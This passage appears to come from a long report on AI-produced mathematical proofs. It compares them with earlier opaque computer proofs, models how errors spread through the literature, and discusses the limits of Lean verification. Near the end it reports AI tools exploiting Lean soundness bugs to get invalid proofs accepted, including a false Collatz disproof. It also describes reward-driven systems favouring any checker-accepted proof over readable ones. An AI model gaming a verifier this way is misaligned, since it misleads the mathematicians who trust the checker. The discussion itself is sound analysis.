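The Riemann proof is useful even to people who never understand it, because it made a century of conditional theorems unconditional at once. The blow-up theorem seems much less useful to people who don't understand its proof, if Tao is right about its applications. So the field for which the open problem mattered most may also gain least from knowing only that the theorem is true.

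### What training rewards

Gamburd expects AI systems to produce unreadable proofs soon because of how companies train the systems. In most subjects, a company has to pay people to grade a system's answers, but in mathematics a proof checker can do this for free. The system attempts a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and training makes the behaviour that led to acceptance more likely.

A system might be able to prove a theorem either with a five-page conceptual argument or by working through 40,000 cases. The checker accepts both, so both earn the same reward. If the proof by cases is easier to find, training makes the system more likely to use that method again. Gamburd complains that "the reader's verdict is not a reward at all".

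In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote at Stanford, Tao said that developers train systems for writing Lean mostly to produce code that compiles, and that the systems neglect structure and reuse. He also described a correct ten-page proof of an Erdős problem by a GPT model. One of its key lemmas was Mertens's theorem, a classical result about primes, but the proof never mentioned this. A human author would have cited the theorem, whereas the model's proof made a minor ingredient look central.

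Gamburd's argument is about what will happen if nobody asks for clarity. Tao thinks better prompting can repair some of the defects, and Sernau's group got a much shorter Riemann proof within five days. A company can also reward whatever it can measure, but no program measures a reader's understanding as easily and reliably as Lean checks correctness.

### The classification of finite simple groups

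Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind and the other critic whom Proofs and Prompts published, thinks that mathematics has already survived unreadable proofs. His main example is the classification of finite simple groups. A finite group is a finite system of symmetries, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the ones that do not break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers do not factor. The classification sorts all the finite simple groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

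Mathematicians cite the theorem even though its proof is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen adds that they routinely use theorems they have not digested, so he sees formally verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools.

The analogy is good for black-box use, and the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives its users stronger evidence than users of the classification had for twenty years. Specialists announced the classification in the early 1980s, but the argument had a gap that they closed only in 2004, and nobody had formally checked the whole proof.

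The analogy is much weaker as a defence of opacity. No single person has absorbed the whole classification, but each part had an author who understood it and whom colleagues could question. Yu and Jia observe that enormous proofs of this kind usually have a hierarchy of lemmas and key insights, which mathematicians can summarise. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, nobody had read even its individual parts, and human understanding of it was mostly missing.

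Nguyen might reply that this is temporary. He says it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI produces, and he thinks the effort could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. The first guides to the Riemann proof suggest that such a group can form quickly around the most famous problem in mathematics, but the hundreds of less famous problems that OpenAI settled in October will not attract as much attention.

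Tao's practical test for whether a proof has been digested is whether somebody can give a talk on it and take questions. Specialists can do this for the classification, each for the parts they know. Tao worries that AI will solve a problem people care about and nobody will be able to give the talk. The field would then not progress, because nobody could use the ideas in the proof. He calls such a result two-thirds of a proof because it has been generated and verified but not digested.

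Tao imagines an automated system turning all the papers on the classification into a million lines of tangled Lean code, from which people learn only that the classification is true. He grants that this would be "in some sense better than not having it". But people might then have less reason to produce a well-organised formal proof, since they would no longer be the first, and volunteers would ask why they should bother. He accepts the argument for harmlessness except for its premise about rewards.

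### A library of every proof

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports a thought experiment by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, in which superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof. Human mathematicians can read any of the books but can never add a new proof. Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work. He says his own job would not change, because it is already to try to understand things.

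The library is a severe test because it has no open problems and nobody in it can earn credit for proving something first. If Litt is right, people who want to understand mathematics would need neither. But his mathematicians presumably still have salaries, and the story doesn't include who pays them to read. If the library holds every proof of a theorem, it also holds the clearest one, although the reader has to find it. A release like OpenAI's usually contains one proof, which may be a poor one to learn from.

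In *The End of Mathematics*, a later talk at an OpenAI summit in August, Litt (2026) described a scenario in which AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway. He said it was not a prediction. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he set out a hopeful alternative in which institutions use AI to deepen human understanding. He thought this would take "a radical rethinking of our profession".

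## What happened to fields after earlier computer proofs

Tao's worry that nobody will bother with a problem once they can no longer be the first to solve it is much older than AI. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer in 1976, they travelled widely to explain their proof, and the head of one mathematics department refused to let them meet his graduate students. According to the historian of mathematics Robin Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, the department head objected that they had dealt with the problem by "totally inappropriate means". He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now work on it, because he would not be the first to solve it, and so "a decent proof might be delayed indefinitely".

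Haken told Peterson (2009) a similar story about a professor at a New York college who kept his students away from the two men in 1981 for fear of their minds "being contaminated". Both stories probably come from Haken, and they may describe the same event. But the department head made a definite prediction, and after fifty years we can check it.

### How the four-colour proof works

To prove that four colours are enough for every map, mathematicians suppose that some map needs five and choose one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for every smaller map, and they try to show that the chosen map can't exist. They can assume that exactly three countries touch at every meeting point, because the general case follows from that one.

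A reducible configuration is a cluster of countries that cannot appear in the smallest map that needs more than four colours. The simplest is a country with three neighbours. If that country is removed, the remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves a colour for the country when it is put back. An unavoidable set is a list of clusters such that every map contains at least one of them. If every cluster in an unavoidable set is reducible, the smallest map that needs more than four colours would have to contain a cluster it cannot contain, so no such map exists.

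Alfred Kempe tried to prove the four-colour theorem in 1879. He showed that every map has a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, and he correctly proved that the cases of two, three and four were reducible. In 1890, Percy Heawood showed that Kempe's argument for five was wrong. Mathematicians eventually repaired the proof in 1976 by using larger clusters of countries in place of the single five-sided one.

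To prove that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians use a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch invented. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has +1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Suppose that in a map where every country has at least five neighbours, no pentagon borders another pentagon or a hexagon. Every neighbour of a pentagon then has at least seven sides. Each pentagon now gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, which leaves it with zero. A heptagon can become positive only if at least six of its seven neighbours are pentagons, but then two of those pentagons border each other, which contradicts the assumption. An octagon receives at most 8/5, so its charge stays negative, as do those of larger countries. No country has a positive charge, but the total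 is still 12, which is impossible. Therefore a pentagon next to a pentagon, and a pentagon next to a hexagon, form an unavoidable set for maps in which every country has at least five neighbours.

Neither of those pairs is known to be reducible, so the proof needed bigger clusters, which are laborious to test. In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. The six countries around it can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these extend directly to the diamond, and swapping pairs of colours elsewhere in the map converts the other fifteen into colourings that do. A cluster with fourteen countries around it has 199,291 such colourings. Appel and Haken needed 487 discharging rules and 1,482 reducible configurations. They examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while three computers ran for 1,200 hours on the rest.

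### What mathematicians disliked about it

Anybody can understand this plan in an afternoon, but nobody could explain why it succeeds. According to Wilson, the mathematician and popular writer Ian Stewart called the answer "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Asked why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, Stewart could only reply that it does. When Haken presented the proof to a packed hall in Toronto in August 1976, a witness who had expected an ovation heard polite applause. Many in the audience were uneasy about the use of a computer, and some seemed to hope for an error in the printouts.

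The mathematician Paul Halmos complained in 1990 that the computer proof of the four color theorem relied in effect on an oracle and that he had learned little from it. He had faith that somebody would eventually write a proof of a few pages, using concepts that mathematicians had yet to develop. Thurston interpreted the controversy similarly.

Not all the leading figures were disappointed. Bill Tutte, who two years earlier had thought the method very unlikely to work, greeted the news with a comic poem about the slaying of a sea monster. Appel and Haken wrote in a popular account that a short proof might turn up some day or might not exist, in which case they thought mathematicians had met a new and interesting type of theorem. They had also learned from their program, which after two years of modifications was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer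 than their own.

The experts who examined the proof most closely were most worried about the part done by hand. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that critics feared errors in the code while nobody seemed bothered about the 10,000 neighbourhoods checked by hand, many of them by Appel's 13-year-old daughter. Wilson reports that she checked 700 pages, found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors, and corrected all but fifty herself. Younger mathematicians may have been quicker to see the problem. When Haken's son lectured on the proof at Berkeley, the story goes, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

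As far as Thomas knew when he wrote *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in 1998, nobody had independently checked all of the hand-worked part of the proof. The most thorough attempt was by a student, Ulrich Schmidt, who checked about 40% of it in the year he had for his master's thesis. So for about two decades the proof was both opaque and, in part, unverified.

### Did anyone look for a decent proof?

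First-rate mathematicians did go back to the four-color problem, though the department head had thought none would. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas, several of them already famous for their work on networks, tried to check the Appel-Haken proof and gave up after a week. They then spent a year constructing their own, published in 1997. Their proof uses the same plan with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and a home computer could check it in a few hours.

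Wilson explains that they were concerned because mathematicians still did not fully accept the old proof, and that the theorem was related to their other work. The doubt about the old proof gave them something to achieve even though they couldn't be first. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes Lean, it will leave no such doubt, so mathematicians will need another motive to look for a better one. The four-colour theorem is therefore a less comforting precedent for AI proofs than it first appears.

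The new proof was easier to use but hardly more illuminating. Some of its rules have a geometric meaning, but Thomas says his team found the others by trial and error, without geometric intuition. Half a century after Appel and Haken, there is still no proof of the kind Halmos wanted. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) reports that some experts think a short proof exists.

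Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four color theorem probably did not delay a better one, since the evidence mostly suggests that none was on its way in 1976. Frank Allaire at the University of Waterloo was a few months from completing his own solution, which also used reducible configurations, and people expected Walter Stromquist, a doctoral student at Harvard, to finish within a year. If Appel and Haken had given up, a similar proof would probably have appeared by 1977.

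Nobody could have tidied this method into a proof by hand, either. Edward Moore had constructed a map in which every reducible configuration has at least twelve countries around it, and a ring of twelve has 22,144 colourings. A proof that people could read needed different ideas, which mathematicians had not found in the more than a century that the problem was open. Somebody might have found them after 1976 if they could still have been the first to solve the problem, but little evidence supports the department head's fear.

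### What the field did with the theorem

Graph theory, the study of networks, did not decline after mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, a result in that field. Some mathematicians used only the theorem's statement, while others needed to look inside the proof.

The clearest example of using a computer proof as a black box concerns Hadwiger's conjecture, which says, roughly, that a network needing a given number of colours must contain, in shrunken form, that many points all joined to one another. Robertson, Seymour and Thomas studied the six-colour case. Without using the four-colour theorem, they proved that a smallest counterexample would have one point whose removal leaves a network that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for that remaining network, and the removed point can have a fifth.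 The original network therefore doesn't need six colours, so it isn't a counterexample. Someone can follow this argument without knowing how the four-colour theorem was proved.

Other results needed the methods used to prove the four-colour theorem. Thomas's student Tom Fowler extended the 633-configuration proof to settle a 1977 conjecture about networks that have essentially only one four-colouring. By 1998 discharging, one of those methods, had become a standard tool in graph theory.

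The later proof also let computers colour maps faster. Appel and Haken's approach takes a number of steps proportional to n⁴ for a map of n countries, and the 1997 proof reduced this to n². Ignoring constant factors, a computer running a million steps a second would need more than eleven days to colour a map of 1,000 countries with the first method and one second with the second.

In 2026 a new proof again reduced the time needed to four-color a map. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) explains that the old proofs could not do better because they guarantee only one reducible configuration, or one equally useful short cycle, somewhere in the map. An algorithm based on them finds it, shrinks the map slightly and starts again, so a map of size n may need about n rounds of n steps each. The new theorem guarantees a number of such places proportional to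 the size of the map, none touching another. Each round can then remove a fixed fraction of the map, which reduces the total to about n log n steps. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the work as a source of important new insights into the nature of graphs. These insights concern how often reducible configurations occur, and they fall well short of the simple explanation people have wanted since 1976.

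Formalisation also produced unexpected mathematics. In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that making the proof more intelligible and elegant would take more use of the computer, not less. He wanted a single run of a program that had itself been proved correct. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research began something similar in 2000, at first only to test how far proof checkers had come. By 2005 he had formalised the entire four colour theorem, following the 1997 proof.

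Gonthier could not use pictures, because a proof checker cannot look at them. He replaced the drawn map with a purely combinatorial object, a set of points and three functions that move between them, following the edges, corners and faces of the map. *Formal Proof* explains that defining flatness in these terms led him to a version of the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside. He proved that his version is equivalent to Euler's formula, and as far as he knew it was a new definition of flatness. He came to think of formal proof as a tool that "compels us to understand why a proof works". But he was writing the formal proof himself, and someone who receives millions of lines written by a machine does not automatically get the same benefit.

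### Must a person be able to survey a proof?

Philosophers took up the Toronto audience's question. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it and be convinced. Nobody can do this with the reducibility calculations. He concluded that if the four-colour theorem counts as proved, mathematicians have changed their idea of proof to allow something like an experiment, and their knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, like knowledge in physics. Haken partly agreed. He told Peterson that somebody had objected, "quite correctly", that a computer is a physical apparatus.

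Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, so changing how they check does not change what they are checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that long calculations on paper also depend on facts about the world, such as how careful the person calculating is. Their point is hard to resist given the 800 mistakes. Thomas made a practical version of this argument. He granted that readers have to take the compiler and the hardware on faith, but thought a person was far more likely to make a mistake in so many cases than different machines were to all produce the same wrong answer.

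As Gonthier pointed out, that defence does not cover a program that correctly carries out a mistaken instruction, because running it again gives the same wrong result. In his formal proof, a general-purpose checker confirms that the program does what the theorem requires. Mathematicians still have to trust the checker, which many other people have tested on other proofs, but this takes much less faith than a reader needed in 1976.

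Even a proof that passes Tymoczko's test can be opaque. A patient reader could survey the whole computer proof of the Robbins conjecture and still not see why the conjecture holds.

### Two strange proofs in the algebra of logic

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three of its laws imply all the others. If x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x", the three laws are that the order of adding does not matter, that the grouping does not matter, and that n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x. The Robbins conjecture was that they do imply the rest. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, worked on it and gave it to students, without success.

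In the 1980s Steve Winker showed that it would be enough to prove that two elements c and d exist with c + d = c. In October 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory finished the argument after searching for about eight days. The proof has fewer than twenty main steps, but some of the formulas are long and look arbitrary, and a reader who checks each one may still not know why the next should help.

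People then worked to make the proof intelligible. Bernd Dahn published a reorganised version in 1998. The knot theorist Louis Kauffman rewrote the argument with nested boxes in place of the nested n( ) symbols, so that he could see the patterns the steps depend on. The question had attracted few people, mostly in logic and automated reasoning, and the proof encouraged those in automated reasoning. McCune and his colleagues went on to search for the shortest possible axioms for Boolean algebra.

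Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, had been looking for the same thing. In January 2000 he found that a single equation suffices:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

The dot in Wolfram's equation can stand for "not both". He also showed that no simpler equation works. His automated proof has 307 steps. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, an essay for the result's twenty-fifth anniversary, he says that nobody, himself included, has made much headway in understanding it.

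Wolfram concentrated on one consequence of the axiom, that a·b = b·a, which takes 104 steps to prove. Written out using only the original equation, with no intermediate results, the proof takes 83,314 steps and passes through an expression of size 63,245. He tried to improve the notation by naming the combinations that occur most often, but this did not shorten the proof enough to help. Next he had the computer prove 1,341 small theorems from the axiom and found 49 lemmas that it used in every proof. Allowing these as extra starting points cut the 104 steps to 51, but he found the result no easier to follow. He also asked language models to explain the proof and received fluent essays that got the details wrong. Those models are now nearly two years old, so their failure is poor evidence of what current ones could do. Wolfram has offered the problem of explaining the proof as an open challenge.

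His proof has remained opaque for more than twenty years and has apparently harmed nobody. It has not attracted many interpreters, as the Riemann hypothesis did within days. He may be right that there is nothing to find, since almost no theorems have short proofs. But the case suggests that an opaque proof stays opaque when few people care about the question.

### Proofs by exhausting the cases

The Erdős discrepancy problem is about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step length d, one can add up the entries at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping at any point. In the 1930s Paul Erdős conjectured that for every sequence and every limit C, some such sum is greater than C or less than −C. A person can settle the case C = 1 by hand, because every sequence of 12 signs has such a sum above 1 or below −1.

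In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa settled the case C = 2. They translated the question into a large set of yes-or-no constraints and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exists. It found a sequence of 1,160 signs that stays within the limit and proved that no sequence of 1,161 does. The proof filled 13 gigabytes, more than the text of Wikipedia at the time. The mathematician Gil Kalai was not concerned that no person could check it, because other programs could.

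Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture in September 2015 without using the solver's result. His argument builds on a 2010 collaboration called Polymath5, which had reduced the problem to multiplicative sequences, in which the sign at position mn is the product of the signs at m and n (the reduction also allows complex numbers in place of signs). He combined this with new work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł on how such sequences behave. His theorem covers every limit C but, unlike the solver's proof, does not yield the number 1,161.

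An earlier computation probably did help. In 2010 the Polymath5 participants used a computer to search for long sequences within the limit of 2 and found some with 1,124 signs. These were nearly multiplicative, which made it more natural to study that kind of sequence. People could notice a pattern by looking at an example, but the 13 gigabytes record, case by case, why every other possibility fails, which is much harder to learn from.

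In the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, Ronald Graham asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4, 5, is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but impossible up to 7,825. They divided the search into about a million parts and ran it for two days on a supercomputer with 800 processors. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, which Varsity's *In mathematics, what counts as a proof?* equates to 10,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. Separate programs checked it, and Graham paid the $100 he had promised.

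Nobody knows from this proof why the limit is 7,825, and perhaps there is no reason beyond the accumulation of cases. Work on the subject continued because the proof settled the question only for two colours. In 2023 Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira proved that if the positive integers are coloured with any finite number of colours, some Pythagorean triple has two members of the same colour. Their methods come from the study of multiplicative functions and do not rely on the solver. The computer scientists applied their technique to other problems, and in 2017 Heule produced a proof ten times as large.

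In both problems, the computer proof did not address the general question. These cases are therefore good evidence that a field can ignore an enormous opaque proof, but they do not show what happens when a machine answers the question that people were working on.

### Twenty-two million verdicts

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024, was the nearest thing before 2026 to mass-produced "true/false" statements. It studied magmas, which are sets with one operation and no further rules. A magma may or may not obey a given law, such as x·y = y·x. The project listed all 4,694 essentially different laws with at most four uses of the operation. For every ordered pair of laws, the goal was to determine whether the first implies the second, which made about 22 million questions.

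Rock-paper-scissors answers one of these questions, whether commutativity implies associativity. Let x·y be the winner of x against y. The order does not matter, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (rock·paper)·scissors is paper·scissors, which is scissors, while rock·(paper·scissors) is rock·scissors, which is rock. For millions of other pairs of laws, small multiplication tables like this one were enough to show that one law does not imply the other, and automated provers handled most of the implications that hold. By April 2025, volunteers had formalised every answer in Lean, with roughly 8 million implications that hold and 14 million that fail.

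No person read most of those proofs, and few people would want to. The interesting implications were the few hundred that the machines could not settle at first. To refute some of them, participants built infinite multiplication tables one entry at a time, choosing each entry so that the assumed law never failed. Others adapted cohomology, a technique from group theory, to build large magmas out of small ones. They also found laws that imply another law in every finite magma but not in every infinite one. The project's write-up left one question about finite magmas open, and the participants could explain exactly why their methods did not settle it.

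In this case, having so many answers helped people find the difficult questions. But hardly any of the 22 million questions had been anyone's research problem before, so no one lost a research goal. The participants had also designed the questions themselves and had a reason to keep working on the hard ones.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the machine settled | What stayed opaque | What people did next |
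|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | The whole conjecture | Why suitable configurations exist | Shorter proofs, faster algorithms, new theorems; no simple explanation |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | The whole conjecture | Why the steps lead anywhere | Rewrote the proof for human readers |
| Wolfram's axiom, 2000 | That one equation suffices | Nearly all of it | Little, apart from Wolfram's own study |
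| Erdős discrepancy, 2014 | The limit C = 2 | Why 1,161 is the threshold | Tao proved the general case by other means |
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | Two colours | Why 7,825 is the threshold | Partial results for any number of colours |
| Equational Theories, 2024–25 | Most of 22 million implications | Most individual proofs, by choice | New constructions for the hard remainder |

These cases show that an opaque proof does not always ruin the subject it enters, but they cannot show how often it does. Nobody chose them at random from all computer proofs, or compared each field with a similar one where the problem stayed open. People remember computer proofs that were famous or led to further work. If a computer settled a small question and its few remaining researchers then left, the case would probably have been forgotten.

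Only the four-colour theorem closely resembles the situation that worries the medallists, in which a machine completely settles a famous problem in an active field. But mathematicians had unusual reasons to return to that theorem, since they distrusted the old proof and wanted better algorithms. All these proofs also arrived years apart. Graph theorists had two decades to get used to the first four-colour proof before its replacement appeared, whereas OpenAI released 372 results in a single day.

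## How unverified proofs can damage a field

The computer proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Robbins conjecture and the Pythagorean triples problem all held up. If one had been wrong, mathematicians could not have avoided the error just by ignoring that proof, because other people's theorems might already have depended on it. More than half of the problems in OpenAI's October 2026 release came without a complete machine-checked proof, so a great deal depends on the assumption that the proofs are correct.

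### How an error spreads

Suppose the 300-page manuscript on the round-trip conjecture has a false step on page 212, and nobody has noticed.

1. A specialist cites the conjecture as a theorem and uses it to prove that balanced networks have some property Q. Her own reasoning is valid.
2. Another author needs Q and cites her paper. He never opens the 300 pages, and his bibliography doesn't mention them.
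3. A textbook includes Q, with a reference to his paper.
4. Somebody finds the false step. The manuscript's author withdraws it, but the textbook's readers have no reason to hear about this.

Q is now unproved, though it may well be true. Mathematicians have to find out whether their work relied on Q and, if it did, whether their results can be proved without it.

If a paper relies on n independent results and each has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 results and a 2% chance of error in each, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The paper then has about a one-in-three chance of relying on at least one wrong result, even if its own reasoning is perfect.

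| Chance of error in each result | 5 results | 20 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

Errors also build up over generations of papers. Suppose 2% of existing results are wrong, and each new paper uses five results from the previous generation and has a 2% chance of adding its own mistake. If no two papers shared a source, 89% of the first new generation would be sound, 53% of the next and 4% of the one after that.

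Papers share sources, so one error can affect many of them. If 100 papers each rest on a different lemma with a 2% chance of being wrong, about two will probably fail, but if they all rest on the same lemma, there is a 2% chance that all of them fail and a 98% chance that none does. A widely used lemma also gets more readers, which is one reason such widespread failures have been rare in mathematics. Most mistakes can also be repaired. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw, which Wiles fixed after another year of work.

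Readers could also often recognise bad mathematics by how it was written. Tao explains in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal". A language model's wrong proof can look as professional as a correct one, so readers are more likely to cite it.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

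Mathematicians once had to rebuild much of the literature of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Between about 1885 and 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and other Italians classified algebraic surfaces, largely by geometric intuition. Their definitions were often loose, and their proofs tended to skip awkward cases.

In 1904 Enriques published a proof of a theorem about how families of curves on a surface can vary, and his colleagues quickly derived further theorems from it. His proof had a gap, as did Severi's proof of the same theorem. Henri Poincaré proved the theorem in 1910 with methods from analysis, but a purely algebraic proof appeared only in the 1960s. Some other claims were false. In 1946 Severi asserted that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting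 at their tips. The maximum is 65, and in 1996 Wolf Barth found a surface with that many.

Outsiders had no reliable way to tell the true theorems from the false ones. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, published a survey of the subject in 1935 and lost confidence in its proofs while writing it. He, Bartel van der Waerden and André Weil then spent years rebuilding the foundations of algebraic geometry with algebra, and Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt them again around 1960. When Kunihiko Kodaira reworked the classification of surfaces in the 1960s, its main results survived.

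The rebuilding took decades, but it made the field stronger, because the new foundations also covered number systems that number theorists cared about. It helped that people could understand the Italians' ideas even when the proofs were wrong, so Zariski and his successors knew what they were trying to repair.

### A theorem in Kyoto

Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is unverified and very hard to follow. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor, and how c compares with the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 9 = 13, this product is 2 × 3 × 13 = 78, much larger than 13. For 1 + 8 = 9, it is 2 × 3 = 6, which is smaller than 9. According to the conjecture, sums like the second are rare. More exactly, for any exponent k above 1, only finitely many sums have c greater than the product raised to the power k.

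In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totalling about 500 pages, that develop a new theory and derive the abc conjecture from it. Workshops in Oxford and Kyoto failed to convince most number theorists. In March 2018, two German specialists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap they saw no way to fix. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His institute's journal, which he edited, published the papers in 2021 after he had recused himself from the decision. Most number theorists still do not accept the proof.

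The dispute has done less harm to the rest of number theory than one might expect, because people outside Mochizuki's circle still write "assuming the abc conjecture". The number theorist Frank Calegari complained in 2017 that abc was a theorem in Kyoto and a conjecture everywhere else. Within the circle, mathematicians have published more work that relies on the disputed step. In 2022 Mochizuki and four colleagues published numerical estimates based on the theory and applied them to Fermat's Last Theorem.

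The main harm from Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has been uncertainty. Mathematicians can neither use the theorem freely nor agree on what is wrong with the proof, and anyone who found another proof might have to argue about whether it was the first. Refereeing did not end the dispute, but Mochizuki himself has suggested that a Lean formalisation might.

### The October release and its error record

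OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems risked putting many more problems in the same position. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI presented 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the problems, leaving about 216 without one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the papers in computer science and neighbouring subjects, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

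Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. OpenAI's spokesperson described this as an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues agree that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

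On 10 October the count was still three withdrawals and 14 repairs. Together they make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, close to the 2% in the worked example, although some of the repairs were trivial. But the figure covers only problems found in the first four days, when hardly anyone had read the papers, so it is a poor guide to how many errors the release contains.

Papers in the release already depend on one another. One shows that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, extending the negative answer to Hilbert's question about whole-number solutions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new papers from the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of the three has a 2% chance of a fatal error, the chance that the theorem has a sound proof is 94%.

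Four other papers in the release cite a better-verified theorem, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Somebody outside OpenAI has replicated its Lean proof. The theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean cannot tell whether a formal theorem is the one that people wanted, and small slips in translation can make an enormous difference.

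Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An author who leaves out "positive" when formalizing it allows 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a program could correctly disprove the formal version even though the real theorem is true. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. Its natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. An author who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that a and b are equal has only said that a is no larger than b.

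A mistaken definition can also make a theorem trivial. If the formal definition of "balanced" accidentally excludes every network with more than two points, the round-trip conjecture becomes easy to prove but no longer applies to the networks that specialists study. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because it is valid under the definition as written.

DeMillo and Lipton give Euler's formula as a historical example of a difficulty in the original idea. The formula states that the corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4. The concepts Euler needed to define solids in a way that excluded these shapes did not exist in 1750, and mathematicians took about a century to work out such a definition. DeMillo and Lipton argue that an AI can similarly misinterpret a conjecture and produce a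 flawless proof of the wrong statement. They say mathematicians looking at the October papers first had to spend days on the definitions to find out whether the model had addressed the intended question.

In practice, a statement is much shorter than its proof. In August, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI had released ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, so a reader who trusted Lean needed to check only the formal statements. Somebody still has to check them, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out at the time. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the larger release matched the original problems. A statement built on Mathlib's established definitions may take minutes to check, but for one that needs twenty new definitions, a specialist has to read all twenty.

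Lean also cannot check whether a problem was open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions that were unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main database of these problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

### A house of cards?

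DeMillo and Lipton think that machine checking could make errors more dangerous, because it concentrates everybody's trust in one place. If Lean's kernel accepts a false theorem and the theorem enters a shared library, every later proof that uses it is suspect. A library that contains both a statement P and its negation can prove any statement Q, because "P or Q" follows from P, and Q must then be true since P is also false. DeMillo and Lipton compare the result to a house of cards and expect the number of undetected flaws to grow with the number of proofs that no human reads.

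There is evidence that Lean's kernel can fail. During what Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", AI tools found ways to make Lean accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that, starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Nanoda, an independently written checker, missed the errors too, so using more than one checker is less reassuring than people usually assume. If two checkers each let through one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. If they share a design flaw, the figure may be much closer to one in a thousand.

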